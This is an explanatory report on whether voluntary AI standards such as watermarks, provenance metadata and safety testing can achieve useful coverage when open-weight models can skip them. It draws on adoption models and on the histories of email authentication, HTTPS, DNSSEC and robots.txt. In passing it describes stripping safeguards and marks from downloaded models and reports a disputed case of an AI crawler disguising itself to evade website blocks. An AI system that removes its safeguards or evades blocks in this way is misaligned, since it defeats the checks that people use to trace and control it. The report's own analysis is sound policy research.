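# Can voluntary AI safety standards reach useful coverage when open-weight models can defect?

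## The question and what counts as coverage

AI companies have adopted safety practices that the law in most places doesn't require. They mark the images and audio their models produce so that people can tell where the material came from, test new models for dangerous abilities before release, and add safeguards against harmful requests. But anyone can download an open-weight model and run it at home without the marks or safeguards, so it is unclear how widely these practices can spread and how widely they must spread to do much good.

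Black Forest Labs, a company that makes image generators, offers its FLUX.2 [klein] models both as a hosted service and as a download. The hosted service returns pictures with signed metadata recording that the company's model made them. The downloadable model needs about 13 gigabytes of graphics memory, according to its page, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [klein] 4B Base*, so it can run on a gaming graphics card. The accompanying code contains an example of a watermark, a hidden pattern in the pixels, and the page links to the metadata standard. A user who deletes the watermarking step gets much the same picture with no mark.

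Now suppose both pictures reach a newspaper's picture desk. Software can read the origin of the hosted one from its metadata. The other has no mark, but for now the desk can infer almost nothing from that, because most holiday photographs have no mark either, and nor does an AI picture that lost its metadata when somebody took a screenshot. OpenAI puts both signed metadata and a watermark on its images, yet its public checking tool has the same difficulty. *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that the tool draws no definitive conclusion when it finds no mark, because people can strip marks out.

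### Why a developer loses control after release

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and alter on their own machines. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers a model learns in training and uses to turn a request into an answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, points out that most developers of these models release only the weights and withhold the training code and data, although people often call the models "open source".

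With a hosted model, every request passes through the developer's servers, so the developer can add a mark, filter the request, ban the user or swap in a repaired model overnight. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), Stephen Casper of MIT, O'Brien and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, outside testers found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. OpenAI can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month at the time of the comparison.

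Anyone who has the weights can trivially disable filters that sit outside the model. Safeguards trained into the weights are harder to remove, but a user can undo those too with enough fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), and Casper and colleagues conclude that developers can only hope to make the job onerous. Users can also avoid marking, either by running the model without the marking software or by stripping out a marking mechanism built into the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes both methods and lists the lack of enforceable labeling among the misuse risks of open release. The framework comes from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, whose support for it is telling because the company releases open weights itself.

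Developers still have some ways to limit misuse of open-weight models. For its larger model, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [dev]*, the company's licence requires users to run filters or review output by hand, and the company reserves the right to check compliance by approaching known deployers at random. It also sends takedown requests to sites that misuse its models. The random checks can't reach deployers the company doesn't know about, such as people running the model at home. For the smaller [klein] 4B models, the company uses the permissive Apache 2.0 licence and only encourages filters. The model page lists forbidden uses, including deceptive content, but adds that nothing on the page restricts the licence.

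Safety work done before release carries over to every downloaded copy of a model. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) reports that an outside firm, Cinder, attacked the company's models and several rivals with nearly 4,000 prompts aimed at producing sexual images of children or of real people without their consent. The company's five models had less than a tenth of the vulnerabilities of other popular open-weight models. That is a real achievement for people who use the models unmodified. The test could not measure what happens after someone fine-tunes a model, which a determined abuser would try.

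### The standards at issue and two older ones

In this report, a voluntary standard is a technical or safety practice that no law requires its adopter to follow, even if business partners press for it. Three kinds of voluntary standards matter for AI.

Provenance marks are signals that software can read. The main ones are watermarks and Content Credentials, which are signed metadata that follows a specification from the industry coalition C2PA. A generator can attach a mark to show that AI made a picture, and a camera or news agency can attach one to show that a picture is genuine. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), an overview from the US standards agency, covers both uses under one heading and warns that an authentic picture can still mislead.

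Visible labels are text or icons that viewers see, such as a line reading "AI-generated" under a video or an icon in the corner. A platform may add one because it found a provenance mark or because the uploader ticked a box. A file can also carry valid provenance metadata that no platform shows to viewers.

The third family is safety testing and safeguards. Developers check whether a model would help with harms such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and they train it to refuse such requests or add filters to block them. Several publish their rules for doing this as safety frameworks. The receiver has no mark to inspect, and outsiders depend largely on what the developer discloses.

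In the European Union, legal duties to mark and label AI-generated content have applied since 2 August 2026. Signing the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* is voluntary, but signatories can use it to prove compliance, while other companies must show that their own methods are adequate. OpenAI cited compliance with the law when it extended its provenance work to text in the EU in October 2026. Growth in marking since August 2026 is therefore weaker evidence of what companies do by choice.

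Two older internet standards also began as optional, and researchers have measured their spread for years. One is email authentication, a group of protocols (SPF, DKIM and DMARC) that let receivers check whether a message comes from the domain it names. The other is HTTPS, which encrypts the connection between a browser and a website and verifies the site's identity. Much of the pressure to adopt both came from gatekeepers, firms between producers and receivers that can warn about, demote or refuse whatever does not follow the standard. The gatekeepers were the big mailbox providers for email and the browser makers for HTTPS.

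### Who stays out

A holdout is anyone who does not follow a standard, for whatever reason. How well pressure works depends a good deal on that reason.

Many holdouts just haven't got round to adopting the standard. According to Hugging Face's documentation for an older downloadable image model, *Stable Diffusion XL*, the software by default adds a watermark only if a separate watermarking package is installed. A hobbyist who never installed the package produces unmarked pictures without having decided to. Similarly, the content delivery networks that serve news publishers' pictures may strip metadata until somebody changes a setting. Better defaults, reminders and deadlines should get most of these people to adopt the standard, because they don't object to it.

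For other holdouts, adoption costs more than it returns. IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body, says that the certificate a publisher uses to sign its identity costs hundreds to low thousands of dollars or euros a year, and that most of the expense comes from fitting signing into the newsroom's production system. A small local paper whose readers never look for Content Credentials has good reason to wait. Cheaper tools would change that, and so would a gatekeeper that penalizes waiting, as Google's Chrome browser recently did with HTTPS. Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025), in *HTTPS by default*, announced that Chrome would ask for the user's permission before a first visit to any public site without HTTPS. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026), in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, confirmed in October 2026 that all users now have the warning by default,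 so a site owner who once lost little by ignoring HTTPS now risks losing visitors.

Defectors stay out on purpose because following the standard would defeat their aim or take away an advantage. A fraudster who needs a victim to believe in a fake photograph will not mark it as fake. Pressuring the fraudster won't work, so the pressure has to be on whoever distributes the photograph or hosts the tool that made it. Defectors who are protecting an advantage are easier to influence. A developer that skips safety tests to launch a month earlier might well run them if large customers refused to buy an untested model.

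Not everyone who runs an open-weight model is a defector. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and that taking a model down from hosting sites significantly hinders casual malicious users. Motivated ones can still find a copy elsewhere. This suggests that defaults in downloadable software could do quite a lot of good, but mostly among people who would not have done much harm anyway.

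### Four ways to measure coverage

Coverage is the share of a stated total that a standard applies to. The total can be almost anything, and advocates tend to quote the one that makes coverage look highest.

It is easiest to count the parties that have signed up to a standard or publish its records or marks. About 190 companies and organisations had signed the European Commission's code by the end of July 2026. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* reports that the community promoting Content Credentials has more than 6,000 members. Neither number shows how many files carry a mark. IPTC says that many organisations are working on support for the standard and that not all have launched it.

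The count is smaller if it includes only parties that enforce, meaning they act when a check fails or is missing. Publishing a record or attaching a mark is not enough. For example, a domain owner can publish an email authentication policy that tells receivers to take no action when a message fails. IPTC describes TikTok automatically labeling uploads whose metadata shows AI origin and LinkedIn displaying a pin on files with valid credentials, but both platforms are responding to a mark that is present. Chrome's warning meets the full definition because it appears when HTTPS is missing.

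Measuring coverage by share of traffic or content weights each party by how much it sends or makes. Engadget's *Google Chrome will finally default to secure HTTPS connections starting in April* reports Google's figure for HTTPS, which was 95 to 99 percent of page visits in Chrome as of 2020 and has plateaued since. A site with no visitors does not lower it, so the figure can be near 100 percent while many sites still don't use HTTPS.

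Share of harm matters most and is the hardest to measure. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, which strongly suggests that much of this severe harm comes from open-weight models. Hosted services could mark every picture they produce and still do little to reduce it.

The last two measures can differ widely. Suppose a platform receives 100,000 AI-generated images in a month, 90,000 from hosted services that mark their output and 10,000 from downloaded models with marking turned off. Of these images, 200 are used in a fraud. Because the fraudsters know about the marks, they make 180 of the 200 with downloaded models and only 20 with hosted services, so the standard covers 90 percent of the content but only 10 percent of the harm.

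In general, if a standard covers a share *c* of content, and an uncovered item is *r* times as likely to be harmful as a covered one, the share of harm it covers is

*c* / (*c* + (1 − *c*) × *r*).

With *r* = 1, harmful items are spread evenly and the two measures agree. In the example, *r* is 81. Even at *r* = 9, a standard that covers 90 percent of the content covers only half of the harm. Coverage also overstates protection, because a marked fraud can still fool someone who never sees the mark.

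### When coverage becomes useful

Coverage is useful when it is high enough that a receiver can act on a missing mark or that harm falls measurably, at a tolerable cost. A standard can achieve either result without the other.

If the invented platform refused every unmarked image, it would stop 180 fraudulent images and turn away 9,820 harmless ones, about 55 for each fraud. If the hobbyists' software then started adding marks by default, and 9,000 of those harmless images acquired them, content coverage would rise to 99 percent. Harm coverage would stay at 10 percent, since no fraudster would have changed anything. But the platform would now turn away fewer than five harmless images for each fraud it stopped, and some platforms might accept that. So it is worth getting the easily moved holdouts to adopt marks, even though they do no harm, because a missing mark then becomes a stronger sign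 of fraud.

A real platform has a harder job because it also receives ordinary photographs, which have no AI mark. To act on a missing mark, it would need cameras and publishers to sign genuine pictures too. IPTC hopes that the absence of C2PA metadata will one day be "signal enough" that content might not be trustworthy, but OpenAI's refusal to conclude anything from a missing mark suggests this won't happen soon.

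How much coverage is useful also depends on the harm. NIST distinguishes harms concentrated on particular people, such as intimate images of a real person, from diffuse ones such as disinformation. A standard that reaches half of the disinformation in circulation may do about half as much good as full coverage. An accurate AI label is little comfort to someone whose face appears in a fake sexual image, so the relevant measure for that harm is how many such images people make and share. Safeguards against weapons assistance probably need the most complete coverage, because a single capable model without them might be enough to cause the harm if a malicious person used it.

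### What the evidence can show

No single kind of evidence measures useful coverage directly. Theoretical models of adoption can show when a standard should spread on its own and when it should stall, but their results depend on estimates of costs and benefits, which for AI marking are mostly guesses.

The long records of email authentication and HTTPS are much firmer evidence, and they can show whether adoption jumped when a gatekeeper changed its rules. Their weakness as a comparison is that the holdouts want different things. A company sending newsletters wants its mail delivered and a shop wants visitors, so mailbox providers and browsers had something to withhold. Someone generating images at home may want nothing from any gatekeeper until they post them.

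In audits of AI labeling, researchers post files they know to be AI-made and check whether the platform labels them. These audits are good evidence of how platforms treat such files, but they cannot measure the share of all AI content online that goes unlabeled, because nobody knows the total. Laboratory tests can establish whether a watermark survives a given attack, but not how many people will try that attack. Experiments on readers mostly record reactions to a label over a few minutes.

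Data on open-weight use need the most caution. The [klein] 4B Base page showed 229,349 downloads in a month, but one person can download a model ten times, and one download can produce a million images or none. Casper and colleagues list the difficulty of tracking spread and use among the basic problems of managing open-weight models. Figures on harm are similarly incomplete because investigators can count only the cases they find. Takedown records cover copies removed from public view but not private copies.

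Published safety frameworks and test results show what companies promised and sometimes what they did. Establishing whether a promise prevented any harm is much harder, because it requires knowing what would have happened without the promise.

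## Theory: adoption thresholds and what a missing mark means

Many security standards offer little benefit to their first adopters. Signing email protects nobody until recipients check signatures, and recipients gain little from checking until a good share of senders sign. *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) presents a simple model of this problem, which separates several obstacles that are easy to confuse but need different remedies.

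### When it pays to adopt

Each user decides separately whether to adopt. User *i* pays a fixed cost *cᵢ* and gets a benefit *bᵢ*(*A*), which depends on *A*, the set of everyone who has adopted. Ozment and Schechter assume that the benefit never falls when somebody else joins. User *i* adopts when

*bᵢ*(*A*) > *cᵢ*.

Users can also adopt at any time without a penalty for being late, so they don't need to guess what others will do. The standard therefore spreads only if users can adopt in an order in which each one gains by joining those who already have. A bank that fears forged messages more than most might go first, which might persuade a second bank, and so on. If nobody wants to go first, nobody adopts, even when a large group would be better off adopting together. Ozment and Schechter call this the bootstrapping problem.

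Anyone who adopts a standard first takes a loss until enough others follow. Some adopters remain worse off even then, though the group's adoption can raise total welfare. The winners could in principle compensate them, but the gains are usually spread across so many people that nobody can easily collect the money.

Defectors like the fraudster with the fake photograph don't fit this model, because they would lose by adopting no matter how many others have joined. The thresholds below apply to holdouts who would join if the terms were better.

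### The cost of refusing unsigned messages

Standards that prove who sent something also leave recipients unsure what a missing signature means. In Ozment and Schechter's example, Bob receives an unsigned email that claims to come from Alice. The message is a forgery if Alice signs all her mail, but it may well be genuine if she has never adopted signing, and Bob usually can't tell which. If he accepts unsigned mail, checking signatures gains him almost nothing, because a forger can leave the signature off. If he rejects it, he cuts himself off from every honest person who doesn't sign, and early on that is nearly everyone he knows.

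A straight-line version with invented numbers shows how this produces a threshold. Let *x* be the share of users who have adopted, *M* the benefit to an adopter once everyone has joined, and *c* the cost of adopting. Let *d* be the cost of cutting off non-adopters when nobody else has adopted yet, and *g* a penalty that a gatekeeper imposes on non-adopters and that an adopter escapes. Adopting breaks even when

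*Mx* + *g* = *c* + *d*(1 − *x*), which gives *x* = (*c* + *d* − *g*) / (*M* + *d*).

With *M* = 10, *c* = 2, *d* = 8 and no penalty, the threshold is 10/18, or 56 percent. At 40 percent adoption, an adopter gets a benefit of 4 and bears costs of 6.8, so adoption stalls. A penalty of 3 lowers the threshold to 7/18, or 39 percent. At 40 percent adoption, the benefit of joining is then 7 against costs of 6.8, so the remaining users have a reason to join. A penalty of 3 still can't start adoption from zero, because the first adopter would lose 7. Starting from zero would require a penalty of more than 10.

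The percentages depend on the assumption that the curves are straight lines. Ozment and Schechter prefer a benefit curve that rises steeply at first and then flattens, because early adopters add more benefit than later ones. With that curve and the same values of *M*, *c* and *d*, the threshold falls to about 20 percent without a penalty and about 4 percent with one. The shape of the curve for AI marks is unknown, so claims that marking will take off at a particular share of adoption deserve little trust. Claims about the direction of each effect are much more reliable.

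Much of the obstacle here is *d*. If it fell to zero, the straight-line threshold would drop from 56 to 20 percent without any penalty. Ozment and Schechter propose to eliminate *d* by letting Bob look up whether Alice signs. If she publishes a tamper-proof statement that she signs all her mail, Bob can reject unsigned mail in her name while still accepting it from everyone else. SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, gets a similar result by having the user's software record which servers have proved their identity before and check that they do so again.

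A lookup works for a picture only when the picture is credited to a source. If a news agency announced that it signs all its photographs, an unsigned picture credited to that agency would be suspect. A picture posted by an anonymous account is credited to no one, so the receiver has nobody to look up and *d* does not change.

The model also assumes that whoever bears the burden of adoption gets the benefit. With AI images, developers bear the burden of adding the mark and platforms bear the burden of refusing unmarked material, but viewers get most of the benefit. Email has a milder version of this split. *Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols* (Hu, Peng and Wang, 2017) redrew the Ozment–Schechter curves for email, and two of the administrators interviewed for it saw no penalty for not adopting. For internet domains that handle no email but that forgers can still impersonate, the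 paper drew the benefit as a flat line, because such a domain gains nothing extra when others adopt. An image generator is in much the same position. It gains nothing extra from marking its images when its rivals mark theirs, so a critical mass of marking generators won't give it a reason to add its own. That takes pressure from customers, platforms or the law.

### Getting over the threshold

The bluntest remedy Ozment and Schechter consider is requiring everyone to adopt the standard. The fine for not adopting must exceed the first adopter's loss, and whoever imposes the mandate must either compensate those who lose by it or face their resistance. They dismiss the idea for the internet because no government could impose a standard on the whole world.

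A partial mandate, such as a government requiring a standard of its own agencies and suppliers, only has to push adoption to the threshold, after which the rest should adopt on their own. If it falls short of the threshold, adoption can stall. Visa and Mastercard made online merchants use HTTPS, but most of the web had no reason to copy them, and in 2006 there were fewer than 300,000 server certificates, compared with 40 million registered .com names.

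Bundling attaches the standard to something that is useful from the first day. A standard can also start inside a single organisation, which can get most of the benefit without waiting for outsiders. Companies bought their first fax machines to connect their own offices, and SSH spread in a similar way. A newspaper's photographers could sign their photographs and its picture desk could check the signatures, even if no one else adopted the standard.

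Groups can also agree to adopt together, as the members of the C2PA coalition are trying to do, though somebody has to recruit the partners, draft the agreement and enforce it. Finally, a government or industry body can subsidise adoption by rewarding adopters or paying for tools that make it cheaper for everyone. Free tools would reduce *c* in the illustration from 2 to 0 and the threshold from 56 to 44 percent. This gain is smaller than the one from solving Bob's lookup problem, which suggests that free signing software won't be enough while receivers still lose too much by refusing unsigned files.

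### What a missing mark tells the receiver

Bob's problem concerns marks that show something is genuine, such as a digital signature on an email or a camera's photo. Much AI policy relies instead on marks that generators attach to their output to show it is synthetic. A missing mark means something quite different in each case.

If 30 of 100 images are synthetic and 80 percent of those carry a mark of synthetic origin, 76 images are unmarked, 6 synthetic and 70 genuine. The probability that an unmarked image is synthetic is then 6/76, or about 8 percent.

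Now suppose that the generators mark nothing and photographers sign genuine pictures instead. If photographers sign 1 percent of their pictures, an unsigned image is synthetic with probability 30/99.3, or about 30 percent, which is roughly what the receiver would have estimated without checking for a signature. If they sign 95 percent, only 3.5 genuine pictures are unsigned, and the probability rises to 30/33.5, or about 90 percent.

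| Share marked or signed | Chance that an unmarked image is synthetic, if generators mark their output | Chance that an unsigned image is synthetic, if photographers sign theirs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30% | 30% |
| 50% | 18% | 46% |
| 80% | 8% | 68% |
| 95% | 2% | 90% |

An unmarked image looks safer as generators mark more of their output, while an unsigned image looks more suspicious as photographers sign more of theirs. If photographers signed 50 percent of genuine pictures, a platform that refused all unsigned images would reject 35 genuine pictures along with the 30 synthetic ones. At 95 percent signing, it would reject 3.5 genuine pictures. Rejecting genuine pictures is the downside of enforcement, represented by *d*(1 − *x*) in the adoption model.

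A generator that doesn't mark its output weakens a scheme that relies on marks of synthetic origin. Its pictures are mixed in with the 70 genuine ones, which makes them more credible, and their credibility grows as other generators mark more of their output. This is the main theoretical reason to worry about open-weight models when AI labels are in use.

Camera signatures that mark photos as genuine work without the cooperation of AI developers. Generated pictures lack these signatures by default, so they can undermine the scheme only if someone forges one, perhaps by stealing a signing key or pointing a signing camera at a screen. Most of the gaps in coverage come from honest people who have old cameras or good reasons to stay anonymous, and from websites that strip metadata.

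In theory, then, marking genuine content is the better defence against defectors, but it is harder to adopt widely than marking AI output. A few large companies run the popular hosted generators and could mark most of their output quite quickly. But signing most genuine photographs requires changing the cameras, phones, editing programs and websites of people who have little to gain from it.

The 8 percent figure is an average over all unmarked images. It applies to a particular image only if whoever made it was as likely as anyone else to use a marking tool, and people who want to deceive will choose tools that leave no mark. Suppose that 5 of the 30 synthetic images are meant to deceive and none of the 5 is marked. Marking then lowers the chance that an unmarked image is synthetic from 30 to 8 percent, but raises the chance that it is meant to deceive from 5 percent (5/100) to 6.6 percent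 (5/76).

The error is worse for the pictures that people argue about. Suppose an editor knows from experience that half the sensational pictures from anonymous accounts are fake. If the fakers marked 80 percent of their work, as everybody else does, a missing mark would lower the editor's estimate from 50 to 17 percent. If they never mark anything, the estimate should stay at 50. An editor who trusted a picture more because it had no AI mark would therefore judge it less accurately than one who had never heard of AI marks, and ordinary readers could make the same mistake.

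### Why people switch off optional security

False alarms can also be so common that acting on a failed check isn't worthwhile. Trammell (2019), in *Optional Security Is Not An Option*, made this argument about any internet protocol security feature that a connection can do without. The paper was a draft that later expired without becoming a standard. *P* is the probability that the feature makes an operation fail and so stops an attack. *Q* is the probability that it makes an operation fail for some other reason, such as a configuration mistake. If *Q* is much greater than *P*, users have an overwhelming incentive to turn the feature off. The incentive is even stronger when the mistake is somebody else's, because the user can't correct it but can disable the check.

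For example, suppose the feature stops an attack in one operation out of 100,000 and fails because of a configuration mistake in one out of 1,000. Users would see 100 pointless failures for every useful one and would probably start treating them all as noise. Judging an alarm by how well it detects attacks, without considering how rare attacks are, is the base-rate fallacy. Trammell cites earlier work on intrusion detection, which found that an alarm was worth investigating only if false alarms were as rare as about one in 100,000.

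For AI images, the size of *P* depends on what the platform is looking for. If it is looking for synthetic pictures, *P* is large, because 30 of every 100 pictures in the example above are synthetic. Fraud is much rarer, so even with 99 percent of its images marked, the platform in the earlier example turned away four or five harmless images for each fraud it stopped.

*Q* can fall, though, as Trammell's account of routing security shows. Networks announce to one another which blocks of internet addresses they can reach, and a system called RPKI lets the holder of a block publish a signed record of which network may announce it. Research from 2017 found that only about 15 percent of the internet's core checked these records, and two thirds of those networks gave announcements that failed the check a lower priority rather than rejecting them. Then the tools improved, a small operator in the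 Netherlands said publicly that it was rejecting such announcements and that nothing bad had happened, and larger networks began to do the same.

APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026), from the Asia-Pacific address registry, reports that 60.3 percent of routes worldwide are currently valid, 2.0 percent are invalid and 37.7 percent are "not found", meaning no record covers them. (These figures count routes with records, so they aren't comparable with the 15 percent of networks that checked.) A network can drop the 2.0 percent that contradict a record and still carry the 37.7 percent without one. It gets some protection straight away and avoids most of the disruption of cutting off non-adopters. Bob would be in the same position if he could look up which of his correspondents sign.

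### DNSSEC: a forecast and what happened

Ozment and Schechter used their model to make a forecast about DNSSEC, a security extension to the domain name system (DNS). DNS is the directory that turns a name such as example.com into a numeric address. In 1990 a researcher reported that attackers could plant false entries in it. DNSSEC, first standardised in 1997, lets the owner of a domain sign its entries so that others can check them.

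Three parties have to act. Someone must sign the domain. The registrar, the company that sold the name, must pass a fingerprint of the signing key to the registry that runs .com or .nl. The resolver, a server that looks up names for users and often belongs to their internet provider, must check the signatures. In slides hosted by eco, the Dutch registry explained that providers will check only if a significant part of the zone is signed, and that domain owners have little reason to sign if nobody checks.

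In 2006 Ozment and Schechter expected a mix of government mandates, bundled technologies and subsidised software to be enough for widespread adoption by those who would benefit, but they did not say how quickly. By 2025 resolvers were checking signatures for 36 percent of users, while only 7 percent of domains had the complete chain of signatures, according to APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026). The gap exists because a provider's choice of resolver determines whether signatures are checked for all its customers, while each domain needs its own signature, as CircleID's *DNSSEC Doesn’t Need a Better Story* points out.

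DNSSEC avoids Bob's problem because a resolver can use the registry's records to check whether a domain should have signatures. It can then reject a forged answer for a signed domain and still accept answers for unsigned domains. This makes it safe for resolvers to start checking, so *d* in the illustration is close to zero. But the owner of an unsigned domain also loses nothing by never signing, so *g* is zero as well.

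DNSSEC's benefit is also small, and APNIC's *Calling time on DNSSEC?* (2024) argues that it goes to somebody other than the registries, resolver operators and other third parties who bear the costs. A browser normally can't tell whether the resolver checked anything, so it has to verify the website itself through TLS, the encryption protocol behind HTTPS. After that, DNSSEC adds little. The article estimates that about 1 percent of lookups involved DNSSEC checking, at a time when more than 97 percent of web requests used TLS. In Trammell's terms, TLS lowered *P* by making a false address less useful to an attacker. Every DNSSEC outage still counts towards *Q*, and APNIC (2025) found that some internet providers were switching validation off.

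Browser makers might have changed this by demanding DNSSEC, but APNIC's *DNS-OARC 30* (2019) reports that the extra time checking takes was a basic obstacle for them. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC-085v2* (2025) has since added some pressure by requiring the authorities that issue website certificates to check DNSSEC from 15 March 2026, but only where a domain has it. The rule protects signed domains, and one with a broken signature can now have trouble getting a certificate. Unsigned domains are unaffected, so the rule gives their owners no reason to adopt DNSSEC.

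Discounts worked much better. Sweden's registry first offered registrars 2.5 percent off the price of each signed domain, with almost no effect. When it doubled the discount to 5 percent, signed domains rose from 4,000 to 172,000 overnight, according to CircleID's *Slowly Cracking the DNSSEC Code at ICANN 43* (2012). The Dutch discount was €0.28 a year per domain, as APNIC's *Why DNSSEC deployment remains so low* (2017) notes. That is trivial for the owner of one domain but adds up for a company that manages hundreds of thousands. By July 2017, 52 percent of .nl domains and 51 percent of .se domains were signed, compared with 0.8 percent of .com, according to van Rijswijk-Deij's *DNSSEC Operational Practices* (2018). Three operators accounted for more than 80 percent of the signed Swedish domains. SIDN's *DNSSEC adoption heavily dependent on incentives and active promotion* comes from the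 Dutch registry, which had a stake in the result, but van Rijswijk-Deij's comparison supports its conclusion. Large operators signed 63 percent of their .nl domains and small ones 9 percent, while in .com, which offered no such discount, both signed about 1 percent.

The discounts secured only the practices that the registries required for payment. They didn't require operators to replace signing keys regularly, which is good practice but fiddly and risky. Large operators followed the key-replacement guideline for 8 percent of their signed .nl domains, and small operators for 39 percent. The registrars Loopia and KPN published keys and signatures for all their domains, but each uploaded the final record needed to check them only for domains under the country code whose registry paid it to. A subsidy for AI marks could fail in the same way if it required companies to attach a mark but didn't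 require a test of whether the mark survived an upload.

Inconvenience explains much of the rest. For *Understanding the Role of Registrars in DNSSEC Deployment*, Chung, van Rijswijk-Deij and colleagues bought domains from the 20 most popular registrars and tried to set up DNSSEC as ordinary customers. Only three supported it on their own name servers, and one registrar installed their record on someone else's domain. GoDaddy charged $35 a year and had 0.02 percent of its domains fully set up, while OVH offered DNSSEC free to anyone who asked and had over 25 percent. At Cloudflare, which runs name servers and other infrastructure for websites, 40 percent of customers who switched DNSSEC on never completed the last manual step. Several national registries have since automated that step, but .com, which has 42 percent of all domains, can't do so until ICANN, which oversees the domain name system,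 approves.

DNSSEC did face the bootstrapping problem the model described, but the proposed remedies worked less well than expected. Sweden and the Netherlands passed 50 percent adoption without an enforcing receiver because a few companies could sign on behalf of everyone else. Hosted AI generators are similar, since one company's decision covers millions of images. When people run open-weight models themselves, no single company decides for them, except to the extent that they all use the same few programs with the default settings.

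### Do Not Track: no threshold to reach

In 2011 browsers began to offer a setting called Do Not Track, which asked websites and their advertisers not to track the user. Websites could ignore it, and those that obeyed gave up advertising income. They gained nothing when others obeyed too. If anything, as more sites obeyed, those that kept tracking had scarcer and more valuable data to sell. Ozment and Schechter's assumption that the benefit of adopting never falls as others join probably doesn't hold here, and without a rising benefit no critical mass can make the standard spread by itself. A developer that skips safety tests while its competitors run them may be in the same position as a site that kept tracking.

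In 2012 Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send the Do Not Track signal by default. This would have greatly increased the number of users asking not to be tracked, but advertising groups replied that they wouldn't honour a signal the user hadn't chosen. Yahoo stopped responding to it in 2014. The World Wide Web Consortium closed its working group on the standard in January 2019 because it had not been deployed widely enough, and Apple removed the setting from Safari the same year.

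Browser protections and legal enforcement worked better. Apple and Mozilla built tracking protection into their browsers, which limits many trackers without their cooperation. California's privacy law gave legal force to Global Privacy Control, a newer signal that, much like the old one, tells a site not to sell or share the user's data. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle the state's allegations, including that it had ignored such signals.

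### Robots.txt and the crawlers that stopped asking

Voluntary compliance with robots.txt lasted far longer. Martijn Koster first proposed the text file in 1994 as a way for websites to list the pages that automated crawlers should leave alone. The formal specification of 2022 warns that these rules are not a form of access control. Search engines mostly obeyed them anyway, because they wanted websites to cooperate and websites wanted the visitors that search engines sent.

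AI companies upset that exchange because their crawlers, which collect text to train models or to answer questions on the spot, send back far fewer visitors than search engines do. A company whose crawler obeys the file also ends up with less text than a rival that ignores it. Website owners could add AI crawlers to their lists, but they could enforce those lists only by blocking the crawlers, which many small sites lacked the skill to do.

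Cloudflare handles traffic for roughly a fifth of websites, so it was well placed to control crawlers' access to them. In July 2024 it gave customers a single switch for blocking AI crawlers. In July 2025 it made blocking the default for new sites and began testing a system that charges crawlers for each page. On sites with blocking turned on, a crawler that identified itself could no longer get in by ignoring robots.txt. The default also protected owners who would never have edited that file.

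Some crawlers were harder to refuse. In 2025 Google used the same crawler for its search index and for the AI summaries above its search results, so a site that blocked it risked disappearing from search. Other crawlers could avoid a block by disguising themselves. In August 2025 Cloudflare reported that it had set up new websites, closed them to all crawlers and asked the AI search company Perplexity about them. Perplexity's service answered with details from the pages, and Cloudflare attributed the visits to a crawler disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity said that Cloudflare had misidentified the traffic.

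A crawler that identifies itself is carrying a mark of synthetic origin. Whatever happened in that case, once Cloudflare blocked crawlers with the mark, those crawlers had a reason to drop it and pass for human visitors. A social media platform that demoted every picture with an AI mark would give its users the same reason to remove the marks, and the penalty would fall on users who complied instead of the others it was meant for.

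Cloudflare now also looks for disguised crawlers by their behaviour, and it lets bot operators sign their requests cryptographically. A website can admit the signed bots it trusts and treat other automated traffic with more suspicion, so a bot gains by carrying this mark of genuineness. But the website still can't judge a request by its missing signature, because nearly all human visitors send unsigned requests too.

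## Email authentication since the early 2000s

Mail server operators face the same problem with unsigned messages that websites face with unsigned visitors, and they have been working on it for more than twenty years. SMTP, the protocol that carries email between servers, dates from 1982 and cannot verify who sent a message. Three later protocols add that check. Senders adopted them slowly until large mailbox providers began refusing mail without them. Most senders then did what the providers required and little more.

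### Following one forged message

An email carries two sender addresses. Mail servers use the "envelope" address to return undeliverable mail, while the recipient sees the one in the From line. SMTP, the protocol for sending email, lets the sender write anything in either, so a fraudster can send an invoice that seems to come from billing@bank.example.

Sender Policy Framework (SPF), which dates from 2003, lets a domain's owner publish a list of the servers that may send its mail. The receiving server checks whether the server connecting to it is on the list for the domain on the envelope. If a fraudster writes bank.example on the envelope, the check fails. But the fraudster can register a cheap domain, list a server for it and put that domain on the envelope instead. SPF then passes, and the recipient still sees the bank's address as the sender.

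With DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the sending server signs the message with a private key, and the receiver fetches the matching public key from the signing domain's DNS records. A valid signature shows which domain signed the message and that nobody has changed the signed parts since. The fraudster can pass this check too, by signing with the cheap domain's key.

Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance (DMARC), a standard from 2015, ties the two checks to the address people see. It requires alignment, meaning the domain in the From line must match a domain that passed SPF or DKIM. The forged invoice passed both checks, but only for the cheap domain, so it fails DMARC.

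The receiver then looks up the bank's policy for messages that fail. *Forward Pass* (2023), a study of email forwarding, describes the three options. Under "none", the receiver should deliver the message as normal. Under "quarantine", it should treat the message as suspicious, usually by sending it to the spam folder. Under "reject", it should refuse the message. DMARC also lets the bank collect reports from receivers about mail sent in its name. A careful domain owner starts at "none", uses the reports to find and fix problems with legitimate mail that fails, and then moves to a stricter policy.

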